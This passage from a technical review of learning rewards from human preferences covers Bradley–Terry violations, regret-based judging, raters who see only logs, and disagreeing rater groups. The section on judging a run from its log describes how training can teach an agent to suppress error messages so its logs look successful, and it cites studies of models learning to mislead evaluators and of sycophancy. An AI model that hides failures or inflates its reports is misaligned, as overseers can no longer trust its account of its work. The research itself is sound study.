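| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.035 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.035 |

People's preferences are the same in every row, yet any of the three replies can rank first. If the reference policy gives each reply equally often and β = 0.25, the second row produces a policy that answers X 76% of the time, although people prefer Z to X in 70% of comparisons. The uneven datasets also have a lower excess loss, because the fit can concentrate on the pair that makes up most of the data, so a developer who compared held-out losses would think the formula fitted those datasets better.

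To find the cycle, the developer can add the log odds of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Under the Bradley–Terry model the sum is zero, but here it is 2.5. With 20 judgements of each pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.85, so 60 judgements are enough to detect a violation this large. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, which is too few for this check. The developer would have to add a third response to some prompts and ask several people about each pair.

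People's choices can violate the model's assumption without reversing anyone's ranking. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and people prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 88% and A to C 95%. Suppose these figures were 78%, 93% and 90% instead. If people compared the three pairs equally often, each answer would win as many comparisons as before, so the fitted rewards would still be 3, 2 and 0. But the odds would no longer multiply as the model assumes, because the first two figures imply odds of about 47 to 1 for A over C, while the actual odds would be 9 to 1.

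Pukdee and colleagues ran an experiment on the same principle. They started with choice probabilities that followed the Bradley–Terry model for 16 made-up items with rewards between −1 and 1. They then added small cycles that left each item's total wins unchanged, and trained a small network on samples from each version.

| Comparisons | Reward error, formula true | Reward error, formula false | Probability error, formula true | Probability error, formula false |
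|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The learned reward approached the same target in both versions, but a large error in the choice probabilities remained when the formula was false. This confirms the theorem, but it is not evidence that violations are harmless. The researchers chose cycles that would not change the best-fitting reward, and cycles in people's real preferences could change it.

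According to the same paper, if the chosen and rejected responses to a given prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The best-of-N data with an independently sampled rejected response were a special case. A developer can arrange this by using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones, but the reward then describes the two generators and may not reflect anyone's values. Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking real datasets for independence, and they warn about pairs in which someone made the good response by editing the bad one. A failed check is a warning sign, but the formula may still hold. For example, it holds when raters who follow it compare two responses from the same model, even though the chosen and rejected responses are generally not independent. The paper gives only a weaker converse,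 that whenever the formula holds, some independent scheme would produce the same choice probabilities. It also acknowledges that independence is hard to test for long texts.

### Reading raters' leanings from the fitted reward

Developers sometimes look at a learned reward to see what raters favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that this can give the wrong answer when people don't choose as the formula assumes. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper's counterexample has two responses that agree with the user and two that correct them. The language model produces these responses 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, and people compare pairs drawn from the model. The last column is calculated from the fitted rewards, which are −0.274, 0.024, 0.145 and −0.281.

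| Pair | Share of comparisons | People choose the first | Fitted reward predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree 1, Agree 2 | 16% | 49% | 43% |
| Agree 1, Correct 1 | 9% | 41% | 40% |
| Agree 1, Correct 2 | 3% | 13% | 50% |
| Agree 2, Correct 1 | 47% | 36% | 47% |
| Agree 2, Correct 2 | 16% | 98% | 58% |
| Correct 1, Correct 2 | 9% | 6% | 60% |

These preferences contain a cycle, since people prefer Agree 2 to Correct 2, Correct 2 to Correct 1, and Correct 1 to Agree 2. Nearly half of all comparisons are between Correct 1 and Agree 2, so the fit gives Correct 1 the highest reward, even though people choose Correct 2 over it 94% of the time.

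Shapira and colleagues measure the average log odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. The average is +0.32, so raters lean towards agreement. If people followed the Bradley–Terry model, this would equal the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. But the fitted reward is 0.07 lower on average for the agreeing responses.

The conflict comes partly from how we measure a leaning. The log odds give great weight to the one pair in which the agreeing response wins 98% of the time. If we count wins instead, agreeing responses win 48% of the comparisons between the groups, a slight lean towards correction. The fitted reward must predict the same 48%, because it matches every response's total wins and wins within a group cancel out. So it correctly predicts which group wins more often here, but gets the average strength of preference wrong.

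Even when the formula holds, the win rate and the average reward can disagree. Suppose all correcting responses have the same reward, 80% of agreeing responses have a reward 1 higher, and the other 20% have a reward 5 lower. Agreeing responses then win 59% of comparisons with correcting ones, but their average reward is 0.2 lower.

The paper also proves a limit on how misleading the fitted reward can be. If all the actual and predicted probabilities between the two groups lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average, then

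$$\text{average reward gap} \;\ge\; \text{average log odds} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the correction is 0.22, so a log-odds lean of more than 0.22 towards agreement must also appear in the fitted reward. In the counterexample, one probability is 98% and the errors are large, so the correction is about 9 and the limit is too loose to be useful.

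The fitted reward is a better guide to what training will do. Shapira and colleagues took several thousand prompts containing a user's mistake or doubt and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers then sampled several new responses and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on these prompts and fell on the others. They had produced the original agreeing and correcting responses by giving the model different instructions, so part of the difference in score may come from style, such as a more encouraging tone.

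### What people judge in a sequence of actions

For behaviour over time, the choice formula also needs a rule for scoring a fragment, and researchers disagree about which rule people use. Christiano and colleagues, like most later work, assumed that people add up the rewards earned within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They score a fragment by its regret, the reward its actions give up compared with acting optimally. When every action has a certain outcome, this is

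$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{summed reward} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where V* is the most reward obtainable from a state onwards. Suppose each step towards a goal costs 1. A fragment that takes two steps towards the goal and one that takes two steps away from it both have a summed reward of −2, so by the usual rule people would be indifferent. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4.

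They also show that even if people do use summed reward, their choices may not be enough to identify the best action. To illustrate the idea behind their proof, suppose a robot can either give up at once, for a reward of −10, or take two ordinary steps to a safe stop. The true reward for each ordinary step is −4, so continuing is better, with a total of −8. If people compare single steps without making mistakes, they are indifferent between the two ordinary steps and prefer either to giving up. They would have the same preferences if the reward for each ordinary step were −6, but continuing would then total −12 and the robot should give up.

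Noisy choices would show that giving up costs 6 more than an ordinary step, but they still would not show whether the same constant had been added to every cost, as described earlier. Adding 3 to every cost also makes giving up the better choice.

People who judge by regret would distinguish all these cases, since giving up has positive regret only under the true costs. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based choices, with or without noise, always determines which policies are best. The highest-ranked fragments are those with zero regret, and they contain exactly the best actions. But judging by regret is demanding, because raters must already be able to recognise the best action when they see it.

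To find out which rule describes people better, the researchers taught participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which they drove a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and moving usually cost a little. After excluding participants who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Regret predicted held-out choices better than summed reward, with a log loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the fragment that improved the van's position more.

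Regret is clearly the better rule, though neither predicts people well. A loss of 0.57 means that the rule gave people's actual choices a typical probability of only 57%. The regret rule succeeded more often when rewards were learned from 90 or fewer choices, but with about 180 or more, both rules led to nearly optimal policies. The researchers also collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the summed-reward rule's results, and without that batch the rule did worse than moving at random.

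### Mistaking one rule for another

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people judge by regret but developers assume summed reward, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage rather than the reward. The optimal advantage of an action is minus its regret. In the earlier example with Start, Halfway and Goal, the best returns are 9 from Start and 10 from Halfway, so the true rewards of 0, 10 and 6 for the three steps become advantages of 0, 0 and −3.

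A robot trained on these numbers still goes via Halfway. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so the highest total a robot can get is zero, and it gets that by always acting optimally. When outcomes are certain, the advantage is the true reward with potential shaping, using V* as the potential. This may explain why methods that assume people judge by summed reward have worked well, even if people don't judge that way.

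When outcomes depend on chance, the learned function may no longer be valid if the environment changes. In the winter example, the advantages are 0 for the ice and −2 for the bridge, so a robot that reuses them in spring will still choose the ice.

Estimated advantages can again be off by a constant, because comparisons between fragments of equal length come out the same whether the advantages are 0, 0 and −3 or 1, 1 and −2. If some loop through the environment has a positive total, a robot trained on the estimates will go round it forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will finish even where carrying on would be better. Knox and colleagues reduce the problem by adding fragments that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step. In 30 small grid worlds, this brought the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to zero,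 but not to zero. Developers who are confident that people judge by regret can avoid the problem by having the robot pick the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state, which requires no further training.

The paper applies this to chatbots. Raters compare single replies in a conversation, and developers usually train the model to maximise the score of each reply without counting later turns. The comparisons don't show whether that score is a reward or an advantage. Maximising it is correct if it is an advantage, because the rater has already taken later turns into account, but if it is a reward, ignoring later turns needs a justification.

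Regret-based learning can also go wrong, because it assumes that people know how the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right may prefer a step left, away from the treasure. A learning algorithm that uses the real grid and assumes the person knows it will infer that something on the left is valuable.

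Their alternative scores a fragment by its summed reward plus the future reward the person expects from its last state. The learner estimates both parts, so the mistaken belief affects the estimated expectation but not the estimated reward. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, two simulated people had the same goal, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both, though it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test involved no real people, so it doesn't show that anyone chooses this way. The delivery game doesn't show this either, because its analysis combined the values of the first and last states, and the two rules differ only in how they treat the first state's value.

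Marklund and Van Roy work out which combinations lead to a reward that matches people's goals, given unlimited comparisons and tasks that never end.

| People judge by | Developer assumes summed reward | Developer assumes regret | Developer assumes reward plus expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
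| Reward plus expected future | No | No | Yes |

The "No" in the first row comes from an example with a good state and a bad one. In the good state, staying gives a slightly lower reward than leaving, but leaving takes you to the bad state, where every step gives a reward of −1. People who look only at the reward of a single step prefer leaving. A developer who assumes their preferences are based on regret concludes that leaving is the best decision.

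The third rule is the safest assumption in the table, since it includes summed reward as the special case in which people expect nothing further. However, it requires learning a second function, and in the simulations learning slowed as people's expectations grew relative to the reward. Choosing pairs carefully avoids much of the dispute over which rule is right. If outcomes are certain and both fragments have the same start state and the same end state, the start and end values cancel and all three rules make the same prediction. Giving the two fragments different lengths would also help to determine the constant.

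### How small errors in the human model become large

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour instead of their choices between pairs. The usual models assume that people act optimally or nearly so. Skalse and Abate find that some errors in this assumption do little damage, but that the inferred reward is highly sensitive to others.

A common model says that people choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature, which sets how noisy their choices are. Assuming the wrong temperature is harmless for many purposes because, as with reward gaps, it only rescales the inferred advantages. Even if choices don't follow this exponential form, the inferred best policy is right as long as people choose the best action more often than any other. The inferred advantage is then zero for that action and negative for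 the rest, although the sizes of the gaps are wrong.

By contrast, Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong beliefs about where actions lead, can cause very large errors in the learned reward. This can also happen with pairwise choices. Suppose people compare the two complete routes from Start to Goal and discount by 0.9, so the returns are 9 for the route via Halfway and 6 for the direct route. A developer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 could fit these choices perfectly with the following rewards.

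| | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Halfway | 0 | −86 |
| Halfway to Goal | 10 | 100 |
| Start to Goal | 6 | 6 |
| Return via Halfway, discount 0.95 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Return via Halfway, discount 0.9 | 9 | 4 |

With the correct discount of 0.9, the fitted reward favours going straight, the wrong route. The STARC distance between the two rewards is then 2, the largest possible. A smaller error in the discount would have the same effect if the rewards were larger, for example −355 and 400 with an assumed discount of 0.91. Small errors in the assumed transition probabilities can have a similar effect, since a large potential can multiply them.

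This is a worst case. Most learning methods are biased towards small rewards and would be unlikely to produce −86 and 100. If the developer also used 0.95 in training, the two mistakes would cancel and the robot would take the right route. Comparisons of single steps would also rule out such rewards. But some error in the discount is probably unavoidable. Skalse and Abate cite behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, which no single discount factor can describe.

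Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find that small, carefully constructed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. But they prove that, under further assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. The main assumption is strong log-concavity, which requires the fit to worsen at some minimum rate as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value in any direction.

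In the Bradley–Terry model, halving a small error in the choice probability for a single pair roughly halves the error in the reward gap. In the example with the two routes, however, the developer can lower the first step's reward by 95 and raise the second's by 100 without changing the fit. The minimum rate is zero in that direction, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Skalse and Abate also object that the guarantee requires a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. They add that the guarantee measures error by the straight-line distance between rewards, which can be small even when the rewards lead to very different behaviour. They also note that the 2022 paper doesn't establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. The two papers are compatible. Improving the human model helps with the differences in reward that the comparisons determine, but there is no such guarantee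 for those the comparisons don't determine.

Learning the human model from the same data as the reward is difficult. Skalse and Abate recount a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that learning the two together, with a preference for simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour but get the person's goals wrong. The delivery game avoided this difficulty because the researchers had told people the reward, so they could test each rule without inferring the reward first. Developers could run similar tests using tasks with payoffs they set, although people may judge a game with stated payoffs differently from a reply to a real question.

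## Accounting for what evaluators cannot see and where they disagree

A person's choices can follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and still be misleading if she sees only part of what the system did. Pooling data from many people causes a related problem, because the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice. In both cases, the choices depend on information that the model never receives.

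### Judging a run from its log

People who rate a chatbot's answer usually haven't seen the web pages the chatbot read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only an observation o, such as a log, of each run s. The evaluator's belief B(s | o) is the probability she gives to each run that might lie behind the observation. She then chooses between observations by the return she expects:

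$$P(o \text{ over } o') = \sigma\big(\bar G(o) - \bar G(o')\big), \qquad \bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

where G(s) is the true return of a run. Standard RLHF ignores the difference between a run and its observation. If each run always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons lead it to give every run the believed return Ḡ of its observation, up to a constant.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only the log, and the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. With their hiding penalty set to 1, the true return is 1 for stopping after the drivers, 11 if CUDA installs, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one. Stopping and a hidden failure leave the same log, which mentions only the drivers. An evaluator who considers the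 two equally likely values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

The table gives average returns for two settings. In one, CUDA installs half the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 50%. In the other, it installs 10% of the time and her suspicion is 90%.

| Policy | True return, 50% setting | Believed return, 50% setting | True return, 10% setting | Believed return, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
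| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% setting, hiding errors looks best to the evaluator, although logging them is better. This would change only if the evaluator's suspicion exceeded 83%. In the 10% setting, the agent should stop, but stopping looks to the evaluator like a hidden failure. Training favours an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure shows that the agent isn't hiding one.

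### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name these two failures using the evaluator's average errors. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates the return of a policy's runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Compared with a reference policy, here the best policy under the true return, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation if E⁺ is higher and the believed return is also higher
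- overjustification if E⁻ is lower and the true return is also lower.

Hiding errors in the 50% setting is deceptive inflation because it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. Attempting CUDA in the 10% setting is overjustification because it lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 and reduces true return by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

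They prove that when observations are deterministic, any policy that is best by believed return but not by true return must show at least one of the two, relative to a truly best policy that does not also look best. The reason is simple bookkeeping. Writing J for a policy's average true return and J_obs for its average believed return,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so it must also have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

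The theorem applies even if the system intends nothing, and it doesn't bound the lost return. It assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay the same whatever policy she is judging. If she knew that the agent always hid its errors, she would read a log showing only the drivers as a failure, and hiding would gain nothing. Lang and colleagues show that believed and true returns agree on average for an ideal reasoner who knows the policy exactly, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic. They cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that real language models learn to mislead evaluators who have limited time or an incomplete view.

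### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes work back to the true return. Let B be the matrix of beliefs, with one row for each observation and one column for each run, and let Γ be the matrix that adds up the rewards of the states in each run. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits unlimited choices exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad BG' = 0, \quad G' = \Gamma R' \text{ for some reward } R'$$

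The change G′ must average to zero under every belief the evaluator might hold and must come from a change in the state rewards. If only G′ = 0 meets both conditions, the choices determine the return up to the constant c. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, and unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

Another example has no such ambiguity. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time the log shows nothing when NumPy installs correctly, so success looks the same as stopping after Python. Suppose the evaluator takes such a log as success 90% of the time and values the log at 5.5. Standard RLHF then gives stopping a return of 5.5, so the agent never attempts NumPy. The true return is 1 for stopping and averages 3 for an attempt that succeeds half the time.

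Other comparisons reveal the mistake. A failed NumPy installation is worth 1 more with Python installed than without it, so installing Python must be worth 1, and stopping right afterwards must also be worth 1. The return x of a silent success then satisfies 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so x = 6, which is the true value.

This doesn't work for CUDA, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks suppression is as likely as not, her choices show only that the returns of the two cases average 11. Returns of 1 for success with normal logging and 21 for success with suppressed errors fit her choices as well as the true returns of 11 and 11. Even a learner with a perfect model of her beliefs could therefore infer 1 and 21 and train the agent to hide errors.

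Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained. They gave the learner the simulated evaluators' exact beliefs and choice probabilities, so the test doesn't show that the method would work with real people. Nobody holds a belief about every possible state of a computer, so they suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that affect the reward. They also suggest showing evaluators the full run in some cases, which would cost more, and letting them question the system about what it did, which requires a way to get accurate answers.

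### When the model of beliefs is wrong

Lang and colleagues also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns, though the proportion can be large. In the NumPy example, the evaluator thinks a silent log means success 90% of the time. A learner that assumes 80% infers a return of 6.6 for silent success instead of 6. If the evaluator thought a silent log meant success only 10% of the time, she would value it at 1.5, and a learner that assumed 5% would infer a return of 11 instead of 6. More comparisons can't correct this, because the wrong return and the wrong belief together reproduce every choice probability exactly.

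Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, find a similar limit when the mistaken beliefs are the learner's own. Their system estimates something hidden, such as a user's goal, from the history of an interaction. People choose according to the correct estimates, but the system fits the reward to its own imperfect ones. Their limit on the reward error is the sum of three terms, for limited data, belief error and regularisation (a stabilising term in the calculation). More comparisons shrink only the term for limited data. With the regularisation they recommend, the other two together shrink roughly with the square root of the belief error, so cutting that error to a quarter about halves them.

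This is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that some error must remain. In the paper's simulations with 10 to 50,000 comparisons, the reward error fell as the number of comparisons grew and was generally larger when the belief error was larger.

### Different populations, the same choices

Now suppose evaluators see everything but want different things. Each person then has their own true reward, and a developer who needs one reward for everybody often aims for the average. In each population below, people follow the Bradley–Terry formula and choose reply P over reply Q 60% of the time.

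| Population | Reward gap, P minus Q | Average gap | Choose P | Choose P both times if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 0.41 | 0.41 | 60% | 36% |
| 75% lean towards P, 25% strongly prefer Q | 1.39 and −8 | −0.96 | 60% | 48% |
| 55% strongly prefer P, 45% lean towards Q | 8 and −2.08 | 3.47 | 60% | 56% |

The fitted reward gap is 0.41 in every case, but it has the wrong sign for the population where a quarter of people strongly prefer Q. Collecting more anonymous choices doesn't correct this. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two populations imply the same choice probability for every question, their datasets follow the same distribution, however many comparisons developers collect for each question.

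More responses can help if the developer knows how many groups there are. With four responses and two groups, there are seven unknowns (three gaps for each group and the groups' relative size) but only six pairs to compare. With five responses, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that a mixture of two groups is identifiable when people compare every pair among at least five responses, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. One exception is two equally large groups with exactly opposite rewards, because every pair then splits 50–50 however strongly people feel.

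This qualifies a claim in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), taken from work by Qin and colleagues, that pairwise choices cannot identify types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. If there are exactly two groups and both follow the Bradley–Terry formula, pairs are usually enough in principle. But developers rarely know the number of groups, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that without information about annotators, no method can recover even the order of average rewards for every possible population.

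### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They show that when people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of being preferred to another response.

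The result follows because, as described earlier, the fit predicts the right total number of wins for each response. A response with a higher fitted reward has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. In the next example, 60% of people belong to one group and 40% to another, and everyone always picks the response they value more.

| Reply | Reward, 60% group | Reward, 40% group | Average reward | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
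|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 60% | 1.24 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

D has the highest average reward and wins a majority against each of the others. The fit still puts E first because everyone prefers E to F. How strongly the majority prefers D makes no difference, and the win rates would be the same if they valued D at 500. Siththaranjan and colleagues express this by writing the Borda count as an average percentile, to which each person contributes only a reply's rank under her own rewards.

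The fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as the average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can differ when opinion is much more divided on some responses than on others. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Suppose a mention of the grants lowers the reward by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The mention raises the average reward by 3.2 points, but users choose the response without it 80% of the time, so training removes it.

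The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport. If everyone in the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer F to E, E's average win rate would fall to 40%, and D would come first.

The ranking also depends on which replies people happen to compare. If D and E are equally common and F makes up less than 20% of the sampled replies, D overtakes E, although nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards estimated for different groups. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons altered the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half of the affected questions, moving about 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough.

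Some of the paper's invented examples show smaller effects than they first suggest. In one, a third of people strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly favour medium ones. The Borda count ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average reward. But they win only 50.3% of their comparisons, so the gap in fitted reward is about 0.01. A policy with a KL penalty and β = 1 would treat all three lengths almost equally, so the main effect is that strong opposing preferences cancel out.

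### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Another version learns a probability for each of several fixed reward levels. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context affects the response. To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between responses. As noted earlier, pairwise choices can't fix the overall scale of such curves, but doubling every mean and spread leaves r² unchanged.

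They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters had picked the more helpful response for half of the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. The bell-curve version gave an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined, so it detected the mixture without labels showing which half each comparison came from.

They also tested the rewards on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward ranked the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions score each response by the first percentile of its distribution.

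| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

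Learning a distribution didn't reduce jailbreaks by itself. Both versions did slightly worse than the standard model until the researchers used the low percentile. Using the low percentile helps here because responses that raters of helpfulness and harmlessness disagree about are often dangerous. It would make the result worse in the Pell Grant example, because the low percentile of a mention is the majority's mild annoyance, and the score would ignore the large benefit to the minority. The method is therefore more useful for finding contested responses for developers to examine than for deciding which side should prevail.

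### What rater identities add

Linking two labels to the same person gives information that anonymous choices lack. In the table of three populations, each population chooses P 60% of the time overall, but the share of people who choose P twice ranges from 36% to 56%. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, then correct the DPO loss for that variation.

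The correction is an approximation that works best when people's gaps are close to the average, so it would be unreliable for a group with a gap of −8. In a small simulation with three types of user, plain DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Even this minimal information can be hard to collect. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a platform with many comparisons overall may struggle to collect repeated comparisons from any single user.

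Labels from every type of user on every pair are enough to learn the policy with the best average reward. Suppose there are two equally large groups with reward gaps of a and b. If one person from each group judges the pair, the odds that both choose P rather than both choosing Q are

$$\frac{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)}{\sigma(-a)\,\sigma(-b)} = e^{a+b}$$

so the unanimous cases reveal the sum of the gaps, and half of that is the average. With gaps of 2 and −5, the two people agree in only 12% of cases, and 95% of those agreements favour Q. The method discards everything else. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any loss function that fits the policy directly and always finds the right answer with enough data must ignore cases of disagreement. Developers can avoid this waste by training a separate reward for each type and averaging the results, which costs more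 computation and storage.

In a test with Llama-3-8B and three invented types of user who preferred different response lengths, using unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the three users' choices for each pair until all three agreed, so these gains required many more labels than the standard method.

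Without such information, a good overall fit can hide large errors for particular groups. *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. The fitted weights were close to zero, with a mean squared error of 0.008 for the combined population but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. The paper recommends that researchers report who the groups are, how uncertain their estimated preferences are, how much the data leave undetermined, and how much the results depend on the assumed mixture, all of which would be useful. However, its claim that pooled pairwise data cannot separate the groups at any sample size is too broad, given the result for two groups and five responses. The simulation shows that a single reward fits both groups badly, which does not mean that the groups cannot be identified.

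### Whether the average is the right target

Even with full information about raters, the average reward depends on how developers compare one person's feelings with another's. Suppose two people both have a reward gap of 2, but one is careful, with a temperature of 0.5, and the other is erratic, with a temperature of 2. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 1 for everyone gives them gaps of 4 and 1, so the careful person counts four times as much in the average. Developers who know which rater made each choice can tell that the two differ in consistency, but not whether they differ in how much they care.

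Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that weighting strong feelings could be dangerous if it means serving whichever group has the most extreme preferences. The Borda count avoids that. Its choice of E in the earlier example is arguably a fair compromise, since D is the worst reply for 40% of people, but the count's dependence on how often F appears is harder to defend.

Shirali and colleagues favour the average because, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group can select different replies for rewards that fit the same choices. With the rewards in the table for D, E and F, that rule selects E, because the worse-off group gets a reward of 1 from E and 0 from D or F. Adding 10 to all of the 40% group's rewards changes none of their choices, but the 60% group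 is then always worse off and the rule selects D. The average ranks the replies the same way in both cases.

This argument shows that comparisons can't support the worst-off rule, but the rule may still be just. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice is social and political, and that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They add that a trained policy shouldn't stand in for a population's collective views, even if it maximises the average correctly. Where a system has information about who is using it, developers could train it on separate rewards instead of an average, although they may still want common standards for truth and safety.

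A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group could measure everyone's gain relative to the same default reply. This cancels the added constants, but the reply selected then depends on the default. If the default is F, the rule selects E, because D would leave the 40% group worse off than F does. If the default is D, the rule selects D, because any change would make the 60% group worse off.

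## Deciding whether rankings are enough

A ranking shows the order of the responses to a prompt but not how much better one is than another. The order is enough for a system that can pick the best response to each prompt separately. A language model can't fully do this, because it uses the same network for every prompt, and training that improves some answers can make others worse. Developers may therefore need to know how large the gaps are, even if everyone agrees on the order.

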